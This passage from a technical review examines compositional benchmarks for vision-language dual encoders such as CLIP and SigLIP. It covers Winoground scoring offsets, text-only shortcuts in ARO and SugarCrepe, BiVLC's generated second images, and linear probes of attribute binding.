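| SigLIP-base | 10.25 → 33.00 | 67.25 | 30.3 → 61.3 |
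| SigLIP-SO400M | 12.25 → 37.25 | 70.00 | 37.0 → 67.3 |

Mean-erasure raises Group Scores on Winoground by 21 to 27 points. The new Group Score provably equals the old Text Score, so the gain is the share of items where the model already chose both captions correctly but failed the original Group Score. Chance for Group Score also rises from 16.67% to 25%, so OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 went from about 8 points below chance to 6 above it.

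The reverse operation, removing the average of the two images from each caption, makes Group Score equal the original Image Score. For CLIP ViT-B/32 that is only 11.25%, a gain of 9 items. On this test, offsets between images lower Group Score far more than offsets between captions do.

ColorSwap shows that dual encoders differ a lot in attribute binding. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 chose the right caption for both images in 35.67% of examples and SigLIP-base in 61.67% (chance is 25%). The generated pictures don't explain CLIP's low score, because its Group Score was 99.67% when Burapacheep and colleagues replaced the colour-swapped pair with a randomly chosen one. ColorSwap's captions are easier than most of Winoground's, though, since the colour word is usually next to its noun.

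Burapacheep and colleagues also trained CLIP on the 700 examples outside the test set. Its Text Score on the test set rose from 35.67% to 72.00% and its Group Score from 11.67% to 63.00%. Mean-erasure could have raised the Group Score only to 35.67%, so training must have corrected many caption choices as well as offsets. The Text Score gain did not carry over to Winoground, where the trained model's score fell from 31.25% to 23.00%.

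### Why search cannot use the correction

Mean-erasure requires both candidate captions. Anudeep and Poddar tested whether a rougher estimate of the shared content would do, using CLIP ViT-B/32 on Winoground:

| Direction removed from the images | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 11.25 | 9.0 |
| Average of the item's two captions | 31.0 | 64.5 | 31.0 |
| Average of an unrelated caption pair | 24.0 | 10.5 | 7.0 |
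| Prompt listing the first caption's nouns | 25.5 | 10.25 | 7.25 |

Removing the average of an unrelated pair made every score worse. So did removing a prompt that named the objects in the item, even though the captions share those objects. The correction also has to be nearly complete. Removing 80% of the shared component raised Image Score to only 30.8%, and removing 90% raised it to 42.0%. Methods that apply one fixed adjustment to every item and a learned replacement for cosine similarity each gained at most 0.75 points of Group Score.

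A search engine could instead estimate the shared direction from captions it retrieves. Anudeep and Poddar took the $K$ captions that scored highest with each image and removed their average. Group Score rose from 9.0% to 14.5% with $K=2$, but was only 9.25% with $K=8$ and 8.25% with $K=32$. The proof does not apply to this method, and Text Score fell by 2.5 to 8 points. Even the gain at $K=2$ came under favourable conditions, because the collection held all 800 Winoground captions and so both captions of each item could be retrieved.

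Image generators have a similar offset. *Are Diffusion Models Vision-And-Language Reasoners?* (Krojer et al., 2023) scored captions with Stable Diffusion, a model that learns to remove noise from pictures. A caption scores well if it helps the model predict the noise added to the image. Some pictures are easier to clean up than others whatever the caption, so the raw score was useless for choosing between images. The raw score gave an Image Score of 0.25% on Winoground, or one item in 400. Subtracting the model's error without a caption raised the Image Score to 10.2%. This correction needs no second caption, so a search engine could use it, but the result was still far below the 25% expected from guessing.

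The cross-image offset affects image search but not image classification, which compares captions for a single image. In the worked example, a person who searches for $T_0$ gets the wrong picture first, even though the correct assignment has the higher total. The search engine has only $T_0$, so it cannot cancel the offset by subtracting the scores for $T_1$. An Image failure caused by an offset may therefore be weak evidence about whether CLIP registers word order, but it is still a search error.

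### Scoring the assignment as a whole

Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, argue that Group Score systematically underestimates models because it can reject an item even when the correct assignment has the higher total similarity. They propose joint matching, which they call GroupMatch, as the fairer measure. They also train the model on the test items, using the assignments it scores higher as labels.

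The training proceeds in rounds. The model first picks the better-scoring assignment for each item, and the researchers keep only those with a large gap between the two totals, typically 15% to 30% of the items. They train on these, let the model choose again, and lower the required gap until more than 90% of the test set qualifies. The table gives Group Score, joint matching and the joint-matching score after this self-training, in per cent:

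| Model | Winoground Group | Joint | Self-trained | ColorSwap Group | Joint | Self-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 7.25 | 60.00 | 65.44 | 12.00 | 77.67 | 85.75 |
| SigLIP-base | 10.25 | 67.00 | 72.50 | 30.33 | 88.00 | 94.25 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.75 | 91.38 | – | 91.08 | 97.42 | – |

Scores rise from Group Score to joint matching mostly because joint matching is an easier criterion. Zhu and colleagues point out that a random scorer would pass one item in six under Group Score and one in two under joint matching. They also note that a model can turn a joint-matching pass into a Group pass by training on the assignment it chose until it has memorised it. This training adds no knowledge of word order, and it would work equally well if the assignment were a lucky guess.

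Zhu and colleagues present GPT-4.1's 91.38% as the first Winoground result above the human figure of 85.5%, but they compare a joint-matching score with a human Group Score. Every item that passes Group also passes joint matching, so the crowd workers would score at least 85.5% under joint matching, and probably more. GPT-4.1's Group Score was 69.75%.

A model can also pass joint matching without choosing the right caption for each image. CLIP ViT-B/32 passed joint matching on 258 Winoground items but passed Text Score on only 124. In the other 134, at least one image scored no higher with its own caption than with the other. Zhu and colleagues could reply that one caption may score higher with every image, for instance because its wording is more common, and that comparing the totals for the two possible pairings cancels this out. The totals do carry information about the correct pairing,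 but using them requires knowing that the two images and two captions match one to one, so they can't help a person who wants a caption for a single photograph.

The method can work without ready-made groups. When Zhu and colleagues matched all the Winoground images to all the captions at once, SigLIP-base assigned 44.38% correctly. This still assumes that every image has exactly one caption in the collection.

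The gains from self-training are smaller, at 3 to 8 points on these two tests, and harder to interpret. Zhu and colleagues sometimes chose a starting threshold outside their usual range because it performed better, so the correct answers may have influenced the set-up.

### How much word order the scores register

The criteria have different chance levels, so their raw percentages are not directly comparable. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the items and guesses on the rest. With a score of $p$ and a chance level of $c$,

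$$k = \frac{p-c}{1-c}$$

For CLIP ViT-B/32 on Winoground, the estimate of $k$ is 29% from joint matching and 8% from Text Score. For SigLIP-SO400M, the estimates are 40% and 16%. The crowd workers' Group Score gives 83%. Real models do not divide items neatly into known and unknown, but by these estimates, little remains of the apparent jump from 9% to 31% under Text Score or 64.5% under joint matching.

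Joint matching shows that the scores contain some information about the correct assignment, since guessing would produce 258 or more passes out of 400 only about four times in a billion. The evidence from Text Score is weaker. Random scoring would usually produce between 21% and 29%. CLIP ViT-B/32's 31.0% is just outside that range, and ViT-L/14's 28.25% is inside it. ViT-B/32 still fails 69% of items after mean-erasure, and all of these items contain a wrong caption choice, which correcting the offset cannot fix.

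CLIP fails on some relations even under the most lenient criterion. Zhu and colleagues tested ViT-B/32 on photographs from What's Up, which show one object in different positions relative to another. On two sets of about 100 pairs that differ in left and right, joint matching gave 40.78% and 55.88%, against 50% for guessing. Pairs that differ in front and behind gave 47.06%. Only the pairs that differ in "on" and "under", at 78.64%, were clearly above chance. Self-training raised the first left-right set to 95.87%, but it changes the encoders. There are only two consistent ways to label left and right, so a small majority of correct labels among the confident guesses may have been enough to shift the whole set toward the correct labeling.

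Dual encoders also do poorly on pairs of nearly identical pictures. Delisle and Perona (2026) built *CompoSET* from 80 generated scenes and 1,776 edits, each of which changes one element and the matching phrase in the caption. An edit alters about 8% of the pixels on average, while the two images of a Winoground item differ in about 97%. All 22 dual encoders had a Group Score below the 16.67% expected from guessing, and the best reached 13.9%. Differences in setting or layout between the two photographs therefore cannot be the whole reason for low scores. An offset can remain after even a small edit, because it needs only a slightly better fit between one image and the shared part of the captions.

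Delisle and Perona also compared changing one object's colour with exchanging the colours of two objects. The models' Group Scores ranged from 17.2% to 52.4% on the changes, but 21 of the 22 models scored 5.8% or less on the exchanges. This is good evidence that the models detect colours much better than they bind them to objects. A low Group Score does not show that the models are systematically biased toward the wrong assignment, although Delisle and Perona draw that conclusion because 5.8% is so far below chance. A model that scored both assignments almost equally would have a margin close to zero, and even small offsets would make it fail nearly every item. The word-sum model, which cannot be biased toward either assignment, scores exactly 0%. A joint-matching score below 50% would be evidence of a bias toward the wrong assignment.

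## Larger tests and the shortcuts inside them

Winoground is too small to show which kinds of sentence cause a failure, and its annotators had to find a second photograph for every item. A second caption is much easier to produce, because a program can make one by editing the first. Most later tests therefore use one image and two captions, the true one and a hard negative. *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* (Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues, 2025) surveys 17 tests of compositional understanding, ten of which use only this format. This format allows tests with tens of thousands of items, but it also lets a model score well without using the image.

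### One image and two captions

In this format, a dual encoder passes an item when $x \cdot (y - y') > 0$, and guessing gives 50%. With 20,000 items, a random scorer would score between 49.3% and 50.7% in 95% of attempts, so even a small departure from chance is statistically meaningful, which is not true of Winoground.

However, dropping the second image can let a scorer do well while ignoring the image. Suppose such a scorer gives each caption $T_j$ a fixed score $t_j$. On a Winoground item, passing Text Score would require both $t_0 > t_1$ and $t_1 > t_0$, which is impossible, so every text-only scorer gets 0%. With a single image, it needs only $t_0 > t_1$. If the wrong captions tend to be clumsier, stranger or longer than the true ones, a text-only scorer can get close to 100%.

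A dual encoder can use the same shortcut. Let $\mu$ be the average embedding of a large set of images. Then

$$x \cdot (y - y') = \mu \cdot (y - y') + (x - \mu) \cdot (y - y')$$

Only the second term depends on the image. The first is positive when the text encoder puts ordinary captions closer to the average image than odd ones, and it can outweigh a second term that has the wrong sign.

### ARO: 50,000 cases from annotated photographs

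Yuksekgonul and colleagues built ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order) mainly from Visual Genome, which has more than 100,000 images with objects, attributes and relations marked by annotators. They chose images in which two annotated objects both take up a good part of the frame, cropped each image to the smallest box that holds both objects, and used the annotations to write a true caption and a swapped one. The relation test has 23,937 cases covering 48 relations. For example, "the horse is eating the grass" is paired with "the grass is eating the horse". The attribution test has 28,748 cases covering 117 pairs of attributes. For example, "the crouched cat and the open door" is paired with "the open cat and the crouched door".

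The order tests use captions from COCO and Flickr30k, two collections of photographs that people have described in full sentences. The model chooses among five captions, so random guessing is right 20% of the time. One caption is the original, and each of the others alters it in a different way, by shuffling only the nouns and adjectives, shuffling all the other words, reordering groups of three words, or scrambling the words inside each group of three.

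CLIP ViT-B/32 chose the right caption in 63% of relation cases and 62% of attribution cases. In the word-order tests, it chose the original caption over scrambled versions in 46% of COCO cases and 59% of Flickr30k cases. Both scores are well above the 20% expected by chance, so CLIP favours normal word order, but it still chose a scrambled caption in more than half of the COCO cases.

Other models had different weaknesses. BLIP, a vision-language model that its developers fine-tuned on COCO, scored 88% on attribution. It averaged 66% on spatial relations and 56% on verbs, compared with 56% and 61% for CLIP. BLIP gave "the grass is eating the horse" a probability of 81% for a photograph of a grazing horse. It scored much closer to chance on word order than on attribution.

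FLAVA scored below chance on order, as it did on relations (25%). A model that ignored word order would score about 50% on relations, so FLAVA must have consistently scored the swapped caption higher. The cause could be the wording of the captions or what FLAVA extracts from the images, and the score can't distinguish between them because each item has only one image.

### Beating the models without the picture

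A person can reject "the grass is eating the horse" without seeing the photograph. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested how well a text-only scorer can pick the true caption this way on ARO and two similar tests, VL-CheckList and CREPE. VL-CheckList replaces an object, attribute or relation in a true caption with another one. CREPE replaces words, swaps them or inserts a negation, and offers a choice among more than two captions. Both generate the wrong captions by rule, and some come out as "Empty zebras" or "Olives and grape inside a plate".

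The researchers compared 17 CLIP models, the largest of which has 2.5 billion parameters, with two text-only baselines. One was Vera, a language model that estimates how plausible a statement is, and the other was a classifier that judges whether a sentence is grammatical. The better baseline beat every CLIP model on nine of the ten parts of the three tests. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

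| Test | Chance | CLIP ViT-B/32 | Plausibility (Vera) | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO relations | 50 | 51.1 | 61.7 | 59.6 |
| ARO attribution | 50 | 61.3 | 82.6 | 58.4 |
| ARO order, COCO | 20 | 37.1 | 59.8 | 74.3 |
| ARO order, Flickr30k | 20 | 47.2 | 63.5 | 76.3 |
| VL-CheckList objects | 50 | 87.0 | 82.5 | 58.0 |
| VL-CheckList attributes | 50 | 68.8 | 74.0 | 52.4 |
| VL-CheckList relations | 50 | 77.0 | 85.7 | 68.5 |

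CLIP scored highest only on VL-CheckList's replaced objects, where the image determines the answer and a caption with the wrong noun often still makes sense. The grammar classifier did best on the order tests because most of the scrambled captions are ungrammatical. Vera did best on attribution, where the swapped captions are grammatical but describe implausible things, such as an open cat.

CLIP's ARO scores are lower here than in the original paper, which reports 63% on relations for the same model. The two groups may have averaged the cases differently. Yuksekgonul and colleagues use macro accuracy for their spatial and verb figures, which weights rare and common relations equally. When a few relations make up most of the test cases, that choice can change the result by several points. In both papers, CLIP scores at most 13 points above guessing.

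These shortcuts cast more doubt on high scores than on low ones. A score of 88% on ARO's attribution test is weak evidence that a model binds attributes to objects, because a model that has never seen an image scores 83%. The same doubt applies to CLIP models retrained on rule-made wrong captions, such as NegCLIP. Hsieh and colleagues found that the gains from this retraining were much smaller on cleaner captions. CLIP's low score of 61% is harder to attribute to shortcuts, because it could have scored 83% by avoiding implausible captions. A low score could still mislead if a bias towards odder captions cancelled what the model took from the picture, but nobody has shown such a bias in CLIP.

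### How SugarCrepe's captions were written and filtered

To remove the shortcuts, Hsieh and colleagues made SugarCrepe, a test with 7,512 items based on COCO images and captions. They used ChatGPT to write the wrong captions and told it to produce fluent, sensible sentences. To replace a word, ChatGPT listed the words in the caption that could be replaced, proposed a substitute for one and wrote the new sentence. For a swap, it first had to decide whether two phrases in the caption could change places and still make sense.

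For example, a rule-based swap turns "A woman standing behind a fence looking at an elephant" into a fence standing behind a woman. ChatGPT's version has an elephant behind the fence looking at the woman, which is odd but possible. In a sample of 100 swaps, a human judge found ChatGPT's caption more sensible than the rule-based one in 68 cases and equally sensible in 28.

The researchers then checked the captions against the images by hand, because an edited caption can still be true. If an image shows a man and a child sitting on a sofa, changing "child" to "girl" may give a second correct caption.

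The last step was a statistical filter. For each item, they computed how much more Vera liked the true caption than the wrong one, and did the same with the grammar classifier. With $M_k$ for the score from model $k$, $T^p$ for the true caption and $T^n$ for the wrong one, the two gaps are

$$g_k = M_k(T^p) - M_k(T^n), \qquad k = 1, 2$$

Each item is then a point $(g_1, g_2)$ in a square from −1 to 1. The researchers divided the square into a fine grid and compared every cell with its mirror image on the opposite side of the origin. If one cell held more items than its mirror, they discarded items at random until the numbers matched. Among the remaining items, each text-only model preferred the wrong caption about as often as the true one. Vera scored 49.2% to 49.6% across the categories, and the grammar classifier scored exactly 50%.

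SugarCrepe has seven categories: replaced objects, attributes or relations; swapped objects or attributes; and added objects or attributes. It leaves out scrambled captions because they are rarely fluent, and negated ones because the word "not" would give them away. Swaps make up only 912 of the 7,512 items, so an average over the whole test is a poor measure of performance on them.

People scored between 97% and 100% in every category. Of the 17 CLIP models, the best reached 96.9% on replaced objects but only 67.5% on swapped objects and 74.9% on swapped attributes. Models that were better at classifying ImageNet pictures also tended to do better on SugarCrepe, with correlations above 0.75 in most categories. But scale helped little on swaps, where even the largest model trailed people by 25 points or more.

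### What the filter missed

Hsieh and colleagues balanced the captions against two particular models, and Udandarao and colleagues tried others. They began with LLaMA2-13B, a language model that predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it. The log-likelihood of a caption with the $n$ tokens $w_1$ to $w_n$ is

$$L = \log p(w_1) + \log p(w_2 \mid w_1) + \cdots + \log p(w_n \mid w_1 \cdots w_{n-1})$$

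and the baseline chooses the caption with the higher value. Every term in the sum is negative or zero, so a longer caption usually gets a lower total. Dividing by the number of tokens removes most of this effect and leaves a measure of how natural the wording is.

They also trained an image captioner on 1.28 billion samples from a web collection and fine-tuned it on COCO. At test time they gave it the two captions without the image and chose the one with the higher likelihood per token. Anudeep and Poddar also tested a rule of always choosing the shorter caption. The table compares these baselines with CLIP ViT-B/32, in per cent. The shorter-caption results cover at most 1,000 items per category.

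| SugarCrepe category | Items | CLIP | Shorter caption | LLaMA2, total likelihood | Captioner without images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced object | 1,652 | 90.9 | 55.0 | 46.3 | 71.6 |
| Replaced attribute | 788 | 80.0 | 51.0 | 59.0 | 74.0 |
| Replaced relation | 1,406 | 69.2 | 54.2 | 67.4 | 81.6 |
| Added object | 2,062 | 77.2 | 98.8 | 92.0 | 97.8 |
| Added attribute | 692 | 68.2 | 99.1 | 93.6 | 99.3 |
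| Swapped objects | 246 | 61.4 | 52.4 | 68.7 | 74.4 |
| Swapped attributes | 666 | 64.0 | 51.1 | 69.5 | 78.4 |

In the "added" categories, the shorter caption is correct about 99% of the time, because each wrong caption is the true caption with something extra, such as a robot toy next to the teddy bear and the stuffed fish. Vera's and the grammar classifier's scores depend little on length, so balancing them did not remove this cue. LLaMA2's accuracy on added objects drops from 92.0% to 16.3% when each caption's total score is divided by its number of tokens. This does not remove the shortcut, since reversing every choice would give 83.7%.

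In 221 of 245 swapped-object pairs and 569 of 666 swapped-attribute pairs, the two captions are equally long, so the length rule can only guess. But the swaps still contain shortcuts, since the captioner without images gets 74% to 78% on them and CLIP gets 61% to 64%. ChatGPT's swapped sentences are sensible, but on average they are less typical of photo captions than the sentences people wrote. Part of the cue is COCO's style, as fine-tuning the captioner on COCO raised its score on replaced objects from 58.5% to 71.6%.

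Filtering with one more model would not necessarily remove the shortcuts. The grammar classifier in SugarCrepe's filter averages 52.7% on the finished test. Two classifiers from the same family, trained to spot paraphrases and duplicate questions, average 67.8% and 68.5%. Flan-T5-XL, a general language model, averages 79.5%. Models pick up different regularities, so a test balanced for one can remain easy for another.

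Other benchmarks have the same problem as SugarCrepe. On VL-CheckList, the best text-only baseline averaged 79.2% and CLIP 71.6%. On VALSE, which covers phenomena such as counting, plurals and pronouns, the best text-only baseline averaged 65.4% and CLIP 64.0%. The VALSE items closest to this report's subject are the action swaps, which reverse who does what to whom. On those, LLaMA2, using only the text, scored 88.6% and CLIP 68.6%.

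Udandarao and colleagues attribute all of this to the fact that people wrote the true captions while a rule or a language model generated the wrong ones. They recommend taking both kinds of caption from the same source, offering more than one true or wrong caption per image (as SugarCrepe++, a later extension, does), and matching several images to several captions at once, as in Winoground's Group Score.

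### BiVLC: a generated second image

Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2024), in *BiVLC*, had already added a second image to each SugarCrepe item. For each wrong caption, they generated four pictures with SDXL-DPO, a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. Annotators chose the best of the four or rejected them all. Other annotators then removed the item if the chosen picture fitted the original caption as well as the original photograph did, or better. The researchers also gave all the captions the same capitalisation and punctuation, so that formatting would not reveal which ones a person had written.

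These steps removed 61% of SugarCrepe's items and left 2,933, each with two images and two captions. They kept about 55% of the replacements and 39% of the swaps, but only 17% of the additions. Many of the additions were ambiguous, because a picture of a bear, a fish and a robot also matches a caption that mentions only the bear and the fish.

Overall results for CLIP ViT-B/32 and for people, who judged a sample of 500 items, are as follows:

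| Scorer | SugarCrepe | BiVLC Text | BiVLC Image | BiVLC Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.93 | 90.40 | 93.00 | 86.80 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 76.56 | 75.83 | 52.40 | 49.06 |
| Random guessing | 50.00 | 25.00 | 25.00 | 16.67 |

CLIP's Text Score on BiVLC is far above its score on Winoground, mainly because most BiVLC items change an object rather than rearrange the caption. As on Winoground, it does worse at choosing images than at choosing captions. CLIP chose the right picture 69.2% of the time when given the original caption and 82.8% when given ChatGPT's, so it somewhat favours the generated picture. Generated pictures show little beyond what the prompt mentions, which may make them a closer fit to any short caption.

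The second image in BiVLC helps identify models that rely on the text. Open CapPa, an image captioner, rates a caption by how likely it would be to generate it. It scored 90.6% on SugarCrepe, higher than every contrastive model in the comparison, and was almost perfect on items with added words. On BiVLC, its Group Score was 42.0%, below CLIP's, and its Text Score on items with added words was 14.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing. It often chose the shorter caption for both images, which is correct for the photograph but wrong for the generated image.

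BiVLC may also contain a shortcut, because one image in each item is a photograph and the other is synthetic. Miranda and colleagues tested this by training classifiers on CLIP's embeddings to tell natural images and captions from generated ones. The image classifier was right every time, and the caption classifier was right 57% of the time. They then matched images to captions by type alone, natural with natural and generated with generated. This gave a Text Score of 66.7% but a Group Score of 19.6%, barely above chance.

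The two scores differ so much because the detector can choose a caption for an image just by ranking two captions by how artificial they seem, but to choose an image for a caption it must decide whether a single caption is artificial, which it does poorly. On SugarCrepe, the same detector chose the right caption 74.6% of the time, almost as often as CLIP. BiVLC's Group Score is therefore hard to raise with this shortcut, but its Text Score calls for some caution, especially for models trained on generated images.

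### BISCOR-CTRL: swaps in rendered scenes

Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, removed the difference in origin altogether. Their test, BISCOR-CTRL, uses scenes in the style of CLEVR, a collection of computer-rendered pictures of simple solids such as cubes and cylinders. Both captions of an item come from the same template, as in "A large cube and a small cylinder" and "A small cube and a large cylinder". The second image is the first scene rendered again with only the relevant property exchanged. Every item swaps colour, size, material or quantity, with 1,000 test items for each.

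A text-only scorer gains nothing here, since each caption is correct for one of the two images. Both images are synthetic and share the same layout, so background and style do not help either. These are the Group Scores for dual encoders that use ordinary cosine similarity, where guessing would earn 16.67%:

| Model | Average | Colour | Size | Material | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.3 |
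| SigLIP 2, base | 4.5 | 3.7 | 9.6 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| SigLIP 2, giant | 4.8 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| Perception Encoder, base | 8.5 | 5.9 | 10.9 | 7.7 | 9.4 |
| Perception Encoder, giant | 3.8 | 5.8 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 5.8 |

Perception Encoder is a family of dual encoders from 2025. All five models score below chance in every category, as nearly all the dual encoders did on Delisle and Perona's colour exchanges. In both cases, the likely reason is that the two images are so alike that small offsets decide the outcome.

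The separate scores on the development items, a further 1,000 per category, fit this explanation. CLIP's Text Score was 12.8% for colour and 2.8% for size, while guessing would give 25%. A model whose embeddings of the two images are nearly equal will usually choose the same caption for both images, and so get one wrong. Perception Encoder's base model did better, with Text Scores of 23.3% to 36.0% across the four categories. Its highest score was for size, the only category where it was clearly above chance.

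Rendered solids look unlike the web photographs these models trained on, which might lower their scores. The unfamiliar look cannot be the main problem for colour, though, because the same frozen encoders do far better on the colour items when they score parts of the picture and parts of the caption separately. Smaller images may also have lowered some scores. Miranda and colleagues reduced every picture to 224 pixels so that all the models had the same input, but the giant Perception Encoder normally takes 448, which could be one reason it scored lower than the base model.

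### Replaced, added and swapped words

BiVLC keeps SugarCrepe's categories of wrong caption, so comparing the two tests shows how adding a second image affects results in each category. The next table gives SugarCrepe accuracy and BiVLC Text and Group Scores, in per cent, for CLIP ViT-B/32 and Perception Encoder's base model.

| Kind of wrong caption | CLIP, SugarCrepe | Perception Encoder, SugarCrepe | CLIP, BiVLC Text | CLIP, BiVLC Group | Perception Encoder, BiVLC Group |
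|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced word | 80.8 | 87.9 | 82.1 | 57.3 | 64.8 |
| Added word | 75.1 | 88.4 | 70.3 | 39.6 | 46.3 |
| Swapped words | 63.3 | 76.8 | 46.5 | 13.7 | 13.4 |
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

CLIP's ability to notice a replaced object holds up in every check. It scored 90.9% on SugarCrepe's replaced-object category, 19 points above the best text-only baseline, and more than half of BiVLC's replacement items replace an object. The evidence for attributes is weaker, because CLIP led the text-only captioner by only 6 points. SugarCrepe gives no evidence that CLIP uses the picture to detect replaced relations, since the text-only captioner beat it by 12 points there. BiVLC might settle the question, but its published scores do not separate relations from objects.

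SugarCrepe alone provides almost no evidence about added words, because always choosing the shorter caption gives a perfect score. BiVLC provides better evidence, because CLIP chose the right caption for both images in 70.3% of the items, which no fixed preference for short or long captions could achieve. CLIP can therefore detect whether an extra object is in the picture, although this result is based only on the 475 additions that passed the annotators' filter.

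CLIP also still fails on swapped words. Its Group Score on BiVLC's 359 swaps is about chance, while people have no comparable difficulty with swaps on SugarCrepe. Its Text Score of 46.5% is clearly above chance, so CLIP does get some of these caption choices right by using the image. However, BiVLC's swaps may be easier for CLIP than swaps in general. Stable Diffusion XL, which generated the images, encodes its prompts with CLIP text encoders, and annotators kept only images that showed the swap correctly. The swaps that most confuse CLIP's text encoder may therefore be missing from the test.

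Perception Encoder is the clearest case of a gain on one test that disappears on another. It beats CLIP by 13.5 points on SugarCrepe's swaps, but its Group Score on BiVLC's swaps is slightly lower than CLIP's. It may have learned which captions sound plausible, which is enough for a text-only model to reach 78% on SugarCrepe's swapped attributes. Or it may choose captions better than CLIP does but still fail on Group Score because one image scores higher than the other with both captions, an error that SugarCrepe doesn't test for. Its Text Score on BiVLC would distinguish these explanations, but Miranda and colleagues report only the Group Score.

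## What each encoder keeps on its own

Every test described so far scores an image against a caption, so a wrong choice could come from either encoder or from the comparison. To separate these, researchers have examined one vector at a time. In simple scenes, both of CLIP's vectors record which colour belongs to which object, even though choosing by match score gives the wrong answer to the same question about half the time. The evidence that the vectors record spatial relations is much weaker.

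### Reading a fact out of a frozen vector

The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on frozen embeddings. To find out whether the image vector records the colour of a cube, they embed many images that contain a cube and fit a weight vector $w_a$ and a number $b_a$ for each colour $a$. The probe then names the colour with the highest value of

$$w_a \cdot f(I) + b_a$$

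Training the probe doesn't change the encoder. If the probe correctly predicts the cube's colour on images outside its training set, the embedding must contain information about that colour in a form that a weighted sum of its entries can extract.

A successful probe does not show that the match score uses this information. To decide between red and blue, the probe projects the image embedding onto $w_{\text{red}} - w_{\text{blue}}$, a direction learned from labeled examples. The match score instead depends on the projection onto $y - y'$, the difference between the two caption embeddings. If these directions are nearly orthogonal, the probe can succeed while the score does no better than chance.

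A failed probe is also hard to interpret, because the information may be there in a form that the probe cannot use. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, give a precise version of this point. They describe a scene with two lists. The feature code $F$ records which features appear anywhere in it, such as red, blue, square and circle. The object code $O$ records which combinations appear, such as a red square. The binding information in an embedding $Z$ is the amount, in bits, that it reveals about the object code:

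$$I(O;Z) = H(O) - H(O \mid Z)$$

Here $H(O)$ is the uncertainty about the objects before seeing the embedding $Z$, and $H(O \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty left after seeing it. A probe's average loss $L$ on new data can't be lower than $H(O \mid Z)$, so $H(O) - L$ is a lower bound on the binding information.

Suppose an image shows either a red square and a blue circle or a blue square and a red circle, with equal probability. Both scenes have the same feature code, so the code doesn't help tell them apart, and $H(O)$ is 1 bit. If a probe always gives the right scene a probability of 90%, its loss is $-\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.15$ bits, and the embedding holds at least 0.85 bits of binding information. If a probe can do no better than 50%, its loss is 1 bit and the lower bound is zero, but the embedding might still encode the scene in a pattern this probe can't detect.

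### Colour probes on CLIP's vectors

Koishigarina and colleagues used probes to test attribute binding in CLIP's image and text vectors separately. They used computer-generated scenes of two objects and captions such as "red cube and blue sphere". One CLEVR-style set shows cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours. Another, PUG:SPAR, shows pairs of animals, but the animal on the left is always blue or covered in grass and the one on the right is always red or made of stone. A probe could therefore predict an animal's attribute from its position. To remove this shortcut, the researchers made PUG:SPARE, with 12 animals in eight colours that do not depend on position.

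Each object had two probes, one trained on image vectors and the other on caption vectors. A cube probe, for example, predicts the cube's colour from the embedding of a scene that contains a cube. The table shows the probes' accuracy for CLIP ViT-L/14 on test scenes, in per cent. The last column shows how often CLIP's match score was higher for the true caption than for one with the attributes swapped, where chance is 50%.

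| Scenes | Probe chance | Image probe | Caption probe | Match score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 12 | 96 | 100 | 56 |
| PUG:SPAR | 25 | 99 | 99 | 51 |
| PUG:SPARE | 12 | 95 | 100 | 50 |

Probes on the smaller ViT-B/32 did slightly worse on images, with 91% on CLEVR and 90% on PUG:SPARE, and about as well on captions.

The chance levels understate what a bag of words could achieve. A probe that knew which two colours were in a CLEVR scene, but not which object had which, would be right whenever the colours were the same and half the time otherwise. The two colours are the same in 8 of the 64 possible colourings, so its accuracy would be

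$$\tfrac{8}{64} + \tfrac{56}{64}\cdot\tfrac12 \approx 56\%$$

Both of CLIP's vectors are far above this level too, so each of them must record something about which colour belongs to which object.

Koishigarina and colleagues ran a control to check that a probe does not succeed on just any high-dimensional vector. They reset CLIP's encoders to random weights and trained them to report which colours a scene contains, with no reward for linking colours to objects. Linear probes on the resulting embeddings reached 66% for images and 85% for captions. The researchers conclude that bag-of-words models lack the structure that binding needs. The image result largely supports this, but 85% is well above the 56% possible with a strict bag of words, so the control's text encoder must have kept considerable binding information even though it wasn't trained to. CLIP's perfect caption score is therefore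 less impressive than it looks, especially since every caption follows the same template.

The design of the test split also limits what the probes show. Koishigarina and colleagues say the test uses unseen compositions, but according to their appendix, they held out combinations of two objects. A scene with a brown cube and a red cylinder may be new to the probe, but it has seen brown cubes next to other objects. The result therefore shows that the probe can still read a cube's colour when its partner and position change, but not that it would recognise the colour of a brown cube if no training scene had contained one. There is reason to doubt that it would. The same researchers trained LABCLIP, a linear map, to align the caption vectors with the image vectors. On a similar dataset that does hold out single colour-object pairs, it scored 1.29%, compared with 94.3% when they reshuffled the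 data so that every pair appeared in training.

All these probes used OpenAI's CLIP models from 2021, so they provide no direct evidence about SigLIP 2 or Perception Encoder. The BISCOR-CTRL results indirectly hint that the newer encoders also keep colour binding somewhere, since they did far better on swapped colours when the researchers compared the embeddings of image patches with those of caption tokens. A pooled vector may retain less.

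### Crowded scenes

Colours become harder to read from the image vector as the number of objects grows. Koishigarina and colleagues rendered scenes with two to ten solids and measured how well probes could read the colours. Accuracy on caption vectors stayed above 80%, while accuracy on image vectors fell from about 90% with two objects to around 60% in crowded scenes. They suggest that captions are easier because each object has its own words, whereas objects in a picture can overlap and the encoder has to separate them.

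The scoring rule accounts for some of the fall. When a scene contains several cubes, the probe must predict all their colours correctly to get credit. If it predicted each colour correctly 85% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all three cubes in a scene right only 61% of the time. But the same rule applies to captions, so it cannot explain the gap between the two vectors.

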